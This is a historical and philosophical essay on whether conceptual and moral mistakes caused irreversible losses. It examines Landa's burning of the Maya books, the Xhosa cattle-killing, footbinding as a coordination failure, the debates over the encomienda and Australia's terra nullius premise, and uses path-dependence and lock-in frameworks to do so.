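# Historical cases where conceptual or moral mistakes locked in irreversible outcomes

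## What counts as a mistaken idea and as an irreversible outcome

Mistaken ideas preceded some of the worst losses in history, such as the ideas that certain peoples owned no land, that a state could breed the "unfit" out of its population, and that hunting could never exhaust a species. But these ideas may not have caused the losses. Profit, disease and armed force explain many of the same events, and sometimes people bring about a disaster that none of them wants because none can avoid it alone. Whether the idea caused the harm matters most when the harm is permanent, since people who correct the idea can then no longer correct the result. The question is hard to answer carefully because "mistake", "cause" and "irreversible" can each mean several things, most of which apply to the burning of Maya books in Yucatán in 1562.

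### The burning at Maní

Diego de Landa, a Spanish Franciscan, reached Yucatán in 1549, learned Maya well enough to improve his teacher's grammar of it, and in 1561 became head of the Franciscans' new province there. *Diego de Landa* (León Cázares, 2003) reconstructs what followed. In May 1562 the friar in charge of the convent at Maní reported a hidden shrine in a cave, with images of the old gods and signs of recent sacrifice. On his orders, interrogators hung suspects by the hands, tied stones to their feet, whipped them and splashed them with hot wax until they said how many idols they kept. Landa took over in June as ecclesiastical judge. On 12 July he held an auto de fe, a public ceremony of sentencing, and burned Maya books, idols, ritual objects and the exhumed bones of Maya whom the friars now took for secret idolaters.

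One sentence of the *Relación de las cosas de Yucatán*, the account of Maya life attributed to Landa, explains why the friars burned the Maya books. They found a great number of them, and because these contained nothing free of "superstition and falsehoods of the Devil" they burned them all, to the great distress of the Maya. Restall (2023), in *The Friar and the Maya*, warns against inferring Landa's beliefs from this text. It is a set of excerpts from a lost compilation, with several authors, and because of the kind of document it is, it contains little about the campaign of 1562. But there is other evidence of what Landa believed. When he defended himself in Spain, he gave up none of his reasoning and showed no remorse. Timmer (1997), in *Providence and Perdition*, uses the case documents to trace his severity to the millenarian ideas of the Spanish Franciscans, who expected the last age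 of the world and saw the conversion of the Indians as part of it.

Two other explanations have been offered for the burning. Timmer suggests that Landa knew Maya prophecy could stir up revolt, and that burning the books, whose calendars were bound up with prophecy, was therefore "a shrewd blow at the root of Mayan rebellion". Popular Archaeology's *Burning the Maya Books* describes the burned "books" as painted sheets of bark or fibre that also recorded fields, water rights and lineages, and asks whether the friars were helping colonists to seize land whose records had been destroyed. That would make Landa's belief a *motivated belief*, one held because it serves the holder's interest. This explanation fits Landa badly, because by León Cázares's account the colonists opposed his severity, fearing a general uprising, and as bishop he later fought them over labour laws that protected the Maya.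 The fear of rebellion is harder to rule out, but it hardly conflicts with the religious belief. Landa may well have thought the books both diabolical and seditious, and either belief would have been a reason to burn them.

Nobody knows how many books burned. EBSCO's *Maya books (destruction of)* (2023) gives twenty-seven, but that figure is not in the sentence in the *Relación*. Popular Archaeology supposes there were a hundred or fewer. Only four books in Maya glyphs survive, in Dresden, Madrid, Paris and Mexico City. Landa was not responsible for the whole loss. EBSCO also records that other clergy burned books and that some books decayed after reaching Europe.

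Within months, the Spanish authorities undid much of what else Landa did that summer. Francisco de Toral, the first bishop, landed in August and refused to allow torture to extract confessions. In January 1563 he closed the trials with some lashes and fines and sent the prisoners home. Landa sailed to Spain to answer charges, was acquitted in 1569 and returned as bishop. None of this could restore the books or bring back the people who had fled to the woods and hanged themselves for fear of the friars.

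### Mistakes and other causes

A *moral mistake* is a false or indefensible belief about who matters, or about what others may do to them. Landa's mistake was to believe that a friar may torture converts and destroy the records of their past for the good of their souls.

A *conceptual mistake* is a wrong category or theory that leads people to misread evidence. One example is the Maya "alphabet" in the *Relación*. Maya scribes wrote in syllables, and the reviewer of the new edition, *The Friar and the Maya* by Restall, Amara Solari, John Chuchiak and Traci Ardren, points out that the list of supposed letters misled many later readers. Scholars also made the opposite mistake, theorizing that the glyphs were not phonetic at all. According to UNC Libraries' *Diego de Landa (1524–1579)*, these theories prevailed even though the manuscript should have helped greatly with decipherment.

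A *plain factual error* is a false belief that closer examination could correct. The claim that the Maya books held nothing but superstition seems to be one. Lost Coast Outpost's *Growing Old Ungracefully Burning History* notes that the surviving Dresden Codex has data on Venus and on eclipses. But Landa's sentence, read strictly, said that no part of the books was free of superstition, and he could have replied that the Maya used their astronomy for divination. The dispute would then be about his category of idolatry rather than the facts, and could easily lead to the moral question of what idolaters deserve. The three kinds of error often occur together like this, and an argument that corrects one may leave the other two in place.

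Unlike all three, a *material cause* requires no error. It explains an outcome by resources, profit, technology, disease or force, which would have had the same effect whatever people believed. The books that rotted in Europe are an example, because damp destroys bark paper regardless of its owners' religious beliefs.

A *coordination failure* is a bad outcome that everyone involved would prefer to avoid but no one can avoid alone. Railway gauges are the usual example. *Path Dependence*, an entry on the economic-history site EH.net, describes how new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even where their engineers favoured another, and how operators have little reason to convert an existing line unless neighbouring lines are converted too. They may all know which gauge is better and still be stuck with the worse one. The book burning at Maní was not a coordination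 failure, because Landa had the authority to spare the books.

### Grades of irreversibility

An *irreversible outcome* is a loss that nothing can undo, or that could be undone only through sacrifices nobody will make.

No amount of money or goodwill can bring back the dead, an extinct species or a text whose last copy has burned. Scholars can sometimes recover part of the knowledge in lost texts, as they did when they worked out the Maya calendar from the surviving codices and the *Relación*, but they cannot recover what only the lost books contained.

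The loss of land titles is irreversible in practice, though not in principle. A legislature could hand back every field that an earlier government took, but other people have since bought the land, built on it and borrowed against it, and undoing all of this would cost more than any government has been willing to pay. Railways have a milder version of the problem because the track is already laid. The economist Paul David listed this "quasi-irreversibility of investment" among the conditions under which a technical choice persists. A loss that could once have been reversed can also become permanent. According to Popular Archaeology, Mexican law still accepts old community canvases as proof of property, and a seventeenth-century canvas, the Lienzo de Coachimalco, was used this way in the late 1970s. If some of the sheets burned at Maní were records of this sort, the fire destroyed the evidence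 anyone could have used to claim the land.

Attitudes such as prejudices and scholarly dogmas may outlive the people who started them by generations, but people can drop them, sometimes quickly, once they see a reason to. An outcome is therefore not irreversible just because it lasts a long time, though a lasting attitude can keep causing irreversible losses.

How permanent a mistaken idea's effects are depends less on how wrong the idea is than on whether someone acts on it before it is corrected, and what that action affects. The alphabet in the *Relación* was a thorough misunderstanding of Maya writing, but scholars eventually corrected it because the glyphs were still there to study.

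### Lock-in and path dependence

Writers on the long-term future often speak of *lock-in*, which is not quite the same as irreversibility. The definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a paper on whether artificial general intelligence could keep institutions stable for millions of years. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand, and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course.

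They considered a more natural definition from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, that lock-in occurs when key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. They rejected it because applying it requires first specifying who could make the change and what options they have. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and remains open to argument. Showing that something is locked in therefore does not show that anyone made a mistake.

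William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but still finds the term awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change the arrangement but never will. Defining a locked-in state as one that very probably persists doesn't help much either, because a society may be locked into a cycle of booms and busts, or its eventual outcome may be settled while its institutions are still changing. If the definition covers all these cases, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary.

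MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", and he sets three conditions for it: the effect could easily not have occurred, it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and it predictably alters the expected value of the future, even the very distant future. The loss of the Maya books meets the first condition and, being permanent, the second. The third is doubtful, because it is hard to say that the loss makes the distant future predictably worse. Most historical losses are like this. MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in flux so far, and he rests his case on what new technology may change. Past cases can show how ideas cause permanent losses, but they are weaker evidence about whether ideas can fix the course of a whole civilisation.

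*Path dependence* means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. It need not involve any error, a point that *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) made against economists who argued that markets get stuck with inferior products. A choice that affects which options are open later is enough for path dependence of the first degree. This is common and may do no harm, as when a boy parts his hair on the left one morning and does so for life.

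In the second degree, some other action a₁ in A₀ would have brought greater total benefits, discounted to the present, but nobody could have known this at t₀. The outcome is regrettable and costly to change, but the choice was not an avoidable error.

In the third degree, people at t₀ already knew, or had a feasible way of finding out, that a₁ was better, and a₀ happened anyway. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate all three with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was harmless. If Beta's superiority emerged only later, buyers were unlucky. If most buyers preferred Beta from the start, and each failed to realise that the others did too, the market made an avoidable error. (The actual history, they argue, bears out neither story of Beta's superiority.)

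The third degree is the one that matters for judging mistaken ideas. An *avoidable mistake* is one that people at the time had the arguments or evidence to reject. Without that restriction, every bad outcome looks foolish in hindsight. The third degree also fits irreversible losses, because Liebowitz and Margolis specify that it applies wherever a feasible improvement once existed, even if none exists today.

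Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that avoidable lock-in to inferior outcomes is common. They argue that people who can see a loss have a motive to find an arrangement that prevents it, and that if every such arrangement costs more than it saves, no better alternative was really available. They have disputed even the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, which David presented as a coordination failure that keeps typists on an inferior layout. In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for locked-in inferior outcomes in private markets, but added that less is known about outcomes outside those markets.

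That qualification matters a great deal here because missions, courts and governments are not markets. The Maya, for example, had no way to buy their books back from Landa. The scheme is also hard to apply to moral questions. It measures an outcome by total benefit, which takes for granted whose benefits count, and moral mistakes are often mistakes about that. Landa reports the grief of the Maya in the same sentence of the *Relación* as the burning, so he knew of it, but he gave it no weight.

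As far as the books' contents go, the burning seems to have been avoidable. Landa spoke the language, had Maya informants and was interested in the script and the calendar; he could have locked the books in a convent. Whether the moral mistake was avoidable is less clear. In 1560 the crown had forbidden friars to imprison, shear or whip Indians, so an argument against the violence was already circulating and had the force of law. But Toral himself, before he sailed, had asked the king to let friars go on punishing converts, and the experts whom the investigators consulted in Spain found no excess in Landa's conduct. Restall and his co-editors regard Landa's campaign as the norm for missions of the period. The charges against him listed by León Cázares range from usurped jurisdiction to cruelty and ambition, but do not include burning the books. The Maya objected to the burning, but there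 may have been no one among the Spaniards who could have stopped it who argued against it.

### The thesis under test

In *Better Futures*, a collection of essays on how to improve the long-term future, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) write that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid a moral catastrophe, in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment, widespread disenfranchisement and rigid social ranks. They use "moral catastrophe" mainly to mean a very large loss of value, regardless of who is to blame. They make the strong claim that these arrangements arose "not out of resource constraints, but out of prevailing moral beliefs".

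They assert this without giving a case, figure or citation. The nearest citation, to the philosopher Evan Williams's argument that every society has moral blind spots, is for their next claim, that people today are also living through a moral catastrophe. The assertion still matters somewhat to the essay, because they go on to argue that a single unnoticed moral flaw could deprive the future of much of its value, and they offer the past as evidence that such flaws are normal.

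The claim is open to challenge on two points. First, it sets beliefs against resource constraints as though no other causes were possible. A planter with plenty of land and money may keep slaves to get even richer, which is neither scarcity nor primarily a moral belief, and a ruler who would prefer milder punishments may be afraid to be the only one who adopts them. Second, the same sentence includes the remark that the wrongness of these arrangements was often not at all obvious at the time, even to the victims. If that is true, many of the mistakes were closer to bad luck in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense than to avoidable error, and it is harder to say what anyone should have done differently. If it is false, and plenty of people did see the wrong, then we have to explain why seeing it changed so little, and interest and force again become possible explanations.

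## How to tell a mistaken idea from an interest or a coordination failure

People who profit from a practice tend to find reasons why it is right. Planters who lived off slave labour said that slavery was good for the slaves, and the profit surely contributed to that belief. So when a false belief accompanies a crime, it may have caused the crime, or the people responsible may have adopted it as an excuse. People write down the reasons they are willing to give, so their letters and speeches will often read the same in both cases.

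*Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, a paper in moral philosophy, illustrates the difference with cockroaches. Someone says that cockroaches are awful and ought to be exterminated and, when asked why, says that they spread disease. That reason supports the conclusion, but it probably isn't why the speaker believes it. The speaker finds cockroaches disgusting and would still want them dead after learning that they were harmless. By the same reasoning, a false factual claim used to defend an old injustice is very weak evidence that people accepted the injustice because of that claim. Philosophers such as Allen Buchanan disagree, and give false factual beliefs a much larger role in explaining why people accepted such injustices.

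### Ideas and interests

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels gave the classic statement of the view that interests come first in *The German Ideology*, which they wrote in 1845–46. They argued that the class that owns the means of material production also controls the production of ideas, so the ruling ideas of any period are those of its ruling class. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Landowners may sincerely believe that God ordained the social ranks, and if they also pay for the schools and churches, their tenants will hear little else. Refuting the doctrine would then achieve little, because as long as the same people owned the land, another doctrine justifying the social ranks would soon replace it.

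The sociologist Max Weber accepted part of this. In a 1915 essay on the world religions, he wrote that interests directly govern what people do, but that the pictures of the world created by ideas have often acted like railway switchmen, setting the tracks along which interests push people's actions. One of his examples was salvation. People in many societies have wanted it, but what they wanted to be saved from and saved for depended on how they pictured the world.

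The economist Dani Rodrik argues in *When Ideas Trump Interests* (2014) that interests themselves depend on ideas. To pursue an interest, people need some notion of what they want, how the world works and what they could do about it, and they can be wrong about all of these. Rodrik also replies to those who treat talk of justice as a cover for self-interest. Hardly anyone campaigns for a policy on the ground that "it is good for me". People presumably use talk of justice, even if it is only a cover, because it persuades somebody. An excuse that persuades bystanders to leave a practice alone helps to keep the practice going, whatever the speaker privately thinks.

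The dispute is about what would have happened if the same interests had existed without the idea. Nobody can observe this directly, but four rough checks are possible.

One test is whether people in the same position rejected the idea. If two landowners with similar estates disagree about serfdom, their estates cannot explain the disagreement. Dissent also helps to show whether a mistake was avoidable, because it shows that arguments against the idea were available at the time. The test is hard to apply because people who seem to be in the same position often aren't, and a dissenter may have had less at stake.

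Another way to tell a mistaken idea from an interest is to check whether believers acted against their own interest, since people seldom make up a belief to justify ruining themselves. Still, a belief that ruins most of its followers can enrich the people who preach it, and someone who gives up money may gain standing.

One test is to compare places with similar interests but different ideas and see whether their outcomes diverged. Places that differ only in their ideas are rare, because peoples with different ideas usually have different rulers, neighbours and property as well.

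The last test, reversal, is whether conduct changed when belief changed but incentives did not. If most people stop believing in a practice but carry on with it, the belief was not keeping it going.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

By the 1850s the Xhosa, a cattle-keeping people in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, had lost several wars and a lot of land to the British Cape Colony. In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse began to report messages from men long dead. She said the people must give up witchcraft, kill all their cattle, stop planting, and build new grain pits and cattle-folds. Then the dead would rise, and new herds would rise with them. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, believed her and backed the order to kill the cattle.

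Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, estimates that about 85 per cent of Xhosa men obeyed. He puts the losses at 400,000 cattle slaughtered and 40,000 people dead of starvation, with at least another 40,000 leaving home in search of food. Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, estimates that by May 1857 some 80 per cent of the Xhosa were dead or wandering. These figures are rough. The cattle count comes from an official's letter of January 1857, months before the killing ended. The 85 per cent figure is based on seven badly affected chiefdoms in British Kaffraria, the part of Xhosa country that Britain had annexed, where only 16.6 per cent of the men counted in January 1857 remained that December. Peires treats the missing men as believers, though hunger may have driven out some unbelievers too.

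The believers destroyed the food they needed to live through the year, and a sacrifice like that is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets that the idea mattered. Part of the slaughter made economic sense. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that reached the Cape on a Dutch ship in 1853, had already killed as many as 100,000 Xhosa cattle, and one chief, Phatho, had lost 2,400 of his 2,500. Nobody could eat the meat of infected animals, and the law forbade selling the hides of those that died, so an owner who expected the disease had good reason to slaughter early. But the disease gave him no reason to destroy his corn and leave his fields unsown.

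The epidemic made the belief more plausible. The Xhosa attributed serious illness to somebody's wrongdoing, usually witchcraft. They also took practical measures, burning the pasture around their herds and keeping strange cattle away. But infected animals can look healthy for a long time, and some herds collapsed eighteen months after their owners thought the danger had passed. A hidden infection therefore looked like a taint that no precaution could remove. This was a conceptual mistake, but Peires denies that it was irrational or a relapse into old superstition. The idea of a general resurrection had come from Christian missionaries, and Nongqawuse's uncle Mhlakaza, who promoted her visions, was a convert who had worked as an archdeacon's servant.

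Many Xhosa rejected the prophecy, some after going to see for themselves. Mjuza, who had fought the British and was the son of an earlier prophet, Nxele, was ready to believe Nongqawuse until he visited her and decided she was a fake. Such doubts make the mistake look avoidable, but the dissenters were not typical of the Xhosa. Peires finds that the core of the unbelievers were wealthy men who had begun to sell meat and grain instead of sharing them as custom required. In one chiefdom at least 6 of the 28 second-rank councillors, or 21 per cent, were unbelievers, against 5 to 10 per cent of the people as a whole. The numbers are small, but they suggest that men with large herds and a market for them found the prophecy easier to doubt.

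Neither lungsickness nor the idea was sufficient to cause the cattle-killing. The disease spread across Africa and produced nothing like this anywhere else. Forty years earlier, Nxele had told people to kill their red cattle and destroy their corn, but there was no destruction on this scale. Within Xhosa country, Chief Anta's herds escaped the disease and he refused to kill. Chief Feni held out for almost a year, through the prophecy's most famous failure in February 1857, and began slaughtering in April when his own cattle fell sick. Loss of land fits the pattern much less well than disease does. The three chiefs who led the killing had lost no land in the last war, while those who had lost most lagged behind.

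The Mfengu, allies of the colony who lived among and beside the Xhosa, lost 90 per cent or more of their cattle in places, yet virtually all of them refused to kill the rest. They are an imperfect control group because they differed from the Xhosa in what they stood to lose as well as in belief. Bouch, in *The Mfengu revisited*, describes how the colony had rewarded them with land fit for crops after the war of 1850–53. We therefore cannot tell from the comparison which difference led them to refuse.

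Reversal is not decisive either. The resurrection did not happen in August 1856, or in November, January or February, and each time the prophets could blame the people who had not yet killed their cattle. The movement ended after a last disappointment in May 1857, when belief had collapsed but there were also few cattle left to kill. Some people had killed their cattle for reasons other than belief. One eyewitness recalled men slaughtering unwillingly under "the stabbing-spears of their relatives", and a councillor named Gxabagxaba killed his herds purely out of obedience to the king.

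Rival explanations attribute the cattle-killing to a plot. Sir George Grey, governor of the Cape, said that the chiefs had planned it to start a war, while many Xhosa have said that Grey planned it himself. *The Late Great Plot*, an article Peires published in 1985, treats the official story of a chiefs' plot as good evidence about Grey's methods but no evidence about the Xhosa. The colonial secretary, Henry Labouchere, called the affair a "delusion" in the House of Commons in December 1857, as Hansard records. Sirayi (1991), in *The African perspective of the 1856/1857 cattle-killing movement*, objects that almost all the white accounts, including the one based on lungsickness, trace the root cause to the Xhosa.

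Peires does not want his work read that way. *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life* (Kros, 2022) reports a seminar at which he laid the blame squarely on the colonists, and above all on Grey. In his view, Grey did not invent the prophecy, but he belonged to a system that had made the Xhosa desperate, and he then used the famine to speed up the conquest. The deaths followed from the cattle-killing and the unsown fields, but the Xhosa lost their land because the colonial government gave almost all of what they had left to white settlers and its own black allies. That made the damage harder to reverse, since the Xhosa could have bred new herds if they had lost only their cattle.

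### Footbinding

Footbinding in China also rested on false beliefs, but correcting them was not enough to end it. When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. Perhaps one girl in ten died of it. The custom began around the eleventh century, and by 1835 it affected 50 to 80 per cent of Chinese women, depending on the place.

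*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) argues that families bound their daughters' feet because other families did. A man's family expected a respectable bride to have bound feet, so a family that didn't bind its daughter's feet risked leaving her unmarried. The table shows the two families' choices, with the payoff to the daughter's family first. The numbers are only illustrative, but Mackie's argument depends on their order.

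| | Son's family wants natural feet | Son's family wants bound feet |
|---|---|---|
| **Daughter's family does not bind** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Daughter's family binds** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both families do best if neither wants footbinding. But once both expect it, a family's payoff falls from 1 to 0 if it changes alone, so neither does. This is a coordination failure like the railway gauges, except that this one harms children.

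With many families, the outcome depends on how many change together. Suppose a hundred other families make up the local marriage market, and x of them have given up binding. Let binding be worth L(x) = x/4 to a family, and natural feet R(x) = x − 30. (These formulas are invented, but the lines slope and cross as Mackie's do.) If no other family has stopped, binding is worth 0 and natural feet −30, so every family binds. Once 30 others have stopped, natural feet are worth 0, so a family that joins them is no worse off than it was under universal binding. Mackie calls this number k. The tipping point t is at x = 40, where x − 30 = x/4. Past it, even a family acting alone prefers natural feet.

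Reformers could close the gap between 30 and 40 by persuasion. If a campaign makes binding seem worse by 6 and natural feet better by 6, the tipping point falls to 24, and thirty organised families are more than enough for the rest to follow. Until that happens, a member of the group could gain by quietly binding, since L(30) is 7.5. On curves of this shape the temptation lasts until t, not just until k as Mackie thinks, so it mattered that the pledges were public and that breaking one damaged a family's honour.

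The history of footbinding fits a coordination failure fairly well. Manchu emperors banned the practice in 1665 and 1847, but neither ban worked. Influential scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century without apparent effect. In 1865 the missionary Justus Doolittle reported that some Chinese thought footbinding useless but conformed for the sake of a proper marriage. On the reversal test, then, changing minds alone did not change conduct. From 1874 missionaries, and later Chinese reformers, organised associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. One society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Peking, the rate of binding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

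The anthropologist Hill Gates disputes the associations' role. The people she surveyed almost never remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding. She found binding more common where girls did work they could do with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and argued that it declined for a material reason, as factory goods displaced the ones girls made. Mackie replies that the two accounts are compatible, and that reformers and elites may have influenced the countryside indirectly. Gates's evidence weakens the claim that pledges ended the custom everywhere, but falling demand for home-made cloth does not obviously explain why footbinding never came back.

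Female genital cutting in Africa, which Mackie explains in the same way, provides better evidence for the model. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60 per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men wanted the practice abolished, yet 66 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. Mackie later learned that villagers in Senegal had come up with the pledge without knowing of his article, and that it was spreading. In UC San Diego's *It Takes a Village or 10*, he says such parents "do it because they love their daughters".

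False beliefs still had a part. Many Chinese thought footbinding was good for health and fertility, and no family could test this without risking a daughter's chance of marriage. The custom also depended on a moral belief. By Mackie's account, it began as a way for powerful men to guarantee the fidelity of their women, and it would not have taken hold if nobody had thought it acceptable to cripple a girl for that purpose. But by the nineteenth century, parents who saw that it was wrong needed other parents to stop with them more than they needed a better argument. Together they could end the custom within a generation, though they could not undo the injury to women whose feet were already bound.

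### Valladolid and the New Laws

In Spanish America, a good argument reached the emperor and became law, but the law largely failed. Under the *encomienda*, the crown granted a colonist the right to tribute, and in practice labour, from Indian communities. Bartolomé de las Casas held such a grant in Cuba but gave it up as unjust in 1514, and he later argued against the system at court as a Dominican friar. Charles V adopted much of his case in the New Laws of 1542, which forbade anyone to enslave Indians and provided that each *encomienda* would pass to the crown when its holder died.

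The colonists of Peru rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro. The royal inspector in Mexico saw that colonists there might revolt too and suspended the most hated clauses. Charles revoked the inheritance clause in October 1545, and the Peruvian rebels killed his viceroy in battle three months later. The ban on slavery remained law, but the *encomienda* lasted into the eighteenth century.

The more famous debate came later, in 1550, when Charles suspended new conquests and called a panel of theologians and jurists to Valladolid to consider whether such wars were just. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that they were, because the Indians were idolaters and what Aristotle had called natural slaves, and because conquest would save the victims of human sacrifice and open the way for missionaries. Las Casas replied that peoples with cities, laws and arts did not fit Aristotle's category, that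 a war of rescue would kill far more innocents than it saved, and that nobody can be converted by force. The panel met again in 1551 but never gave a joint verdict, and both men claimed to have won.

Las Casas is a nearly perfect case of dissent because he had held the same kind of property as the colonists he opposed. The colonists profited from believing they had a right to Indian labour, and lost nothing by it. When the crown changed its official position in 1542, their incentives stayed the same and most of them went on as before. This points to interest. Las Casas's argument may still have influenced the New Laws, though it was not necessarily their only cause. Charles had his own reason to stop the colonists from becoming a hereditary nobility an ocean away, and Las Casas may have succeeded partly because his argument suited Charles.

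### Motivated belief

Sepúlveda's motives are harder to judge than the colonists'. He never crossed the Atlantic and held no *encomienda*, so he may well have sincerely believed his doctrine. The colonists valued it, and in 1554 the town council of Mexico City voted him a gift of jewels and clothing worth two hundred pesos. The doctrine spread, or at least found patrons, because it was useful to other people, so proof of his sincerity would not explain why his audience agreed with him.

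The four tests work best when belief and interest conflict, as they did for the Xhosa who destroyed their own corn. When both favour the same action, either may have been enough to cause it. A colonist who profited from forced labour and also thought Indians were natural slaves might have acted the same without the doctrine, or without the profit. Comparing him with dissenters helps only a little, because those who gave up the profit may have been unusual to begin with. The tests also cannot detect an interest that has shaped a belief without the believer noticing, since such a person will pass any check on sincerity and may even make sacrifices for the cause.

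Motivated beliefs can also be true. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* finds it historically plausible that class interest and selfishness distorted the moral thinking of earlier societies, as is often claimed. But the same motives may also explain modern beliefs in equality. The political theorist Judith Shklar traced egalitarian liberalism to the lower and middle classes' fear of terror by authoritarian rulers. If she was right, these classes had a selfish motive for a belief that most readers today would call correct, so a selfish motive is not enough to show that a belief was mistaken.

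## Legal doctrines that took land and could not be undone

A belief used to take land can become the legal basis of everyone's property, which gives even people who no longer believe it a reason to keep it in force. From 1788 Britain treated Australia as *terra nullius*, land that belonged to nobody. Australia's High Court rejected that premise in 1992, but by then governments had spent two centuries granting the land to other people, and the court left those grants in place.

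### How the premise became law

James Cook sailed for the Pacific in 1768 under secret orders to take possession of useful places "with the consent of the natives". He could act without consent only where nobody lived. In 1787 the government told Arthur Phillip, the first governor of New South Wales, to land, secure his people against attack and start cultivating, and did not mention consent. *Why Terra Nullius?* (2005), by the legal historian Stuart Banner, attributes the change to reports from Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks. They described a huge country with very few people, who had no farms, did not want British goods and would not resist. Banks had seen only a little of the coast. He guessed that the interior was empty because he doubted that anyone could live there without fish.

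The lack of farms mattered because of a theory about the origin of property. Roman writers believed that people first divided up land when they learned to plough. By the eighteenth century, Adam Smith and others had developed this idea into a theory of four stages of society (hunting, herding, farming and commerce), in which people began to own land only at the third. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel concluded in 1758 that wandering peoples did not truly possess their land, and that crowded farming nations could settle on it. This conceptual mistake led colonists to discount evidence they had recorded themselves. Phillip soon reported that the natives were far more numerous than anyone had supposed. David Collins, the colony's first judge, wrote that a man named Bennelong called an island near Sydney Cove his own, said it had been his father's, and meant to leave it to a friend.

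Britain treated New South Wales as uninhabited for thirty years before lawyers put that premise into words, in disputes that had nothing to do with Aboriginal land. In 1819 a judge and a governor disagreed about whether the Crown could tax the colonists without Parliament. The government's law officers said it could not, because Britain had neither conquered New South Wales nor received it by treaty, but had taken possession of it "as desert and uninhabited". Three years later a Colonial Office lawyer used the same reasoning about the governor's power to make laws. Neither side in these disputes had any reason to challenge the description, and Aboriginal people took no part in them.

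The most authoritative statement also came from a dispute between colonists. In 1823 the governor granted William Hutchinson 1,400 acres at Sydney, on the condition that the Crown could take back up to ten acres for public purposes. When the colony took ten acres for a park in 1882, a later owner sued, arguing that the Crown's condition was void under an English rule against conditions that bind land indefinitely. The judges therefore had to decide how much English law had arrived with the settlers. In the Privy Council's *Cooper v Stuart* (1889), Lord Watson said this depended on the type of colony, and he classed New South Wales as a territory "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law" when Britain annexed it. The owner lost the ten acres, and later judges took Watson's remark as settling the status of the whole colony.

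In *Milirrpum v Nabalco*, decided by Justice Blackburn in 1971, Aboriginal clans in the Northern Territory sued over a mine on their land. Blackburn found that they lived under a "subtle and elaborate system" of law, as much a government of laws as any he could imagine. But he treated the classification of a colony as a legal matter that no evidence about its people could alter, and held that he had no power to reopen it. The clans therefore lost, even though their evidence had shown that the premise behind the classification was false.

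Some historians deny that there was any such doctrine. *Error Nullius Revisited*, by Connor, argues that terra nullius "had nothing to do with our colonial history", and that perhaps only one Australian historian had used the term before 1977. Connor seems to be right that the label is recent. The older premise that the land was "desert and uninhabited" was also first used to decide which laws applied, not who owned the soil. But colonial judges soon used that premise against Aboriginal owners as well. In 1847 the Supreme Court of New South Wales held that the Crown owned all the land it had not yet granted, because there was "no other proprietor".

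### Batman's treaty and the growth of reliance

The mistake was avoidable, at least after the first few years, because many people at the time saw that the premise was wrong. Governor Philip Gidley King told his successor in 1807 that he had always considered Aboriginal people "the real Proprietors of the Soil". In 1837 a House of Commons committee called a people's right to its own land "plain and sacred", and found that settlers had received land in Australia without any regard to that right.

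In 1835 John Batman, acting for a group of investors, made a treaty with Aboriginal leaders for more than half a million acres around Port Phillip Bay, where Melbourne now stands. He promised yearly payments of blankets, knives, clothing and other goods. Governor Richard Bourke declared the purchase void that August. The investors hired the barrister Stephen Lushington, who advised that the land did not belong to the Crown. The government's lawyers had an answer that did not depend on terra nullius, because British colonies had long forbidden private purchases from indigenous people, which made the deal void whoever owned the land. But Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary, also rejected Lushington's opinion, and he did so because of its consequences. In 1836, 48 years after the first landing, he wrote that accepting it would "subvert the foundation on which all Proprietary rights in New South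 Wales" rested.

In 1835 Glenelg's department told the planners of South Australia that it had no ground for disputing the tribes' title to the land there. The planners promised to respect native property "wherever such right may be found to exist". In practice, an official called the Protector of Aborigines chose small plots to hold for the tribes, and the planners sold the rest. On the reversal test, official belief had changed but the incentives had not, and settlers went on taking the land. The critics asked for little more than the planners already offered. George Fife Angas, one of the colony's founders, testified in 1841 that its settlers had dispossessed families whose lands had exact boundaries. He then proposed setting aside a tenth of the unsold land for them, with settlers as trustees.

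Banner argues that the critics held back because every landowner's title went back to a Crown grant, and every grant depended on the assumption that the land had been the Crown's to give. His best evidence is the reverse case in seventeenth-century New England, where many colonists held land bought from Indians. In the 1680s the imperial government announced that Indians could pass on no title, which would have made those purchases worthless. A group of Boston merchants protested that in that case "no Man was owner of a Foot of Land in all the Colony", and the government backed down. The New Englanders defended existing titles in the same way as the Australians, although their premise was true and the Australians' was false. Because landowners come to rely on whichever rule is adopted first, which makes it hard to change, a mistaken idea does most of its damage while officials are still choosing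 the rule.

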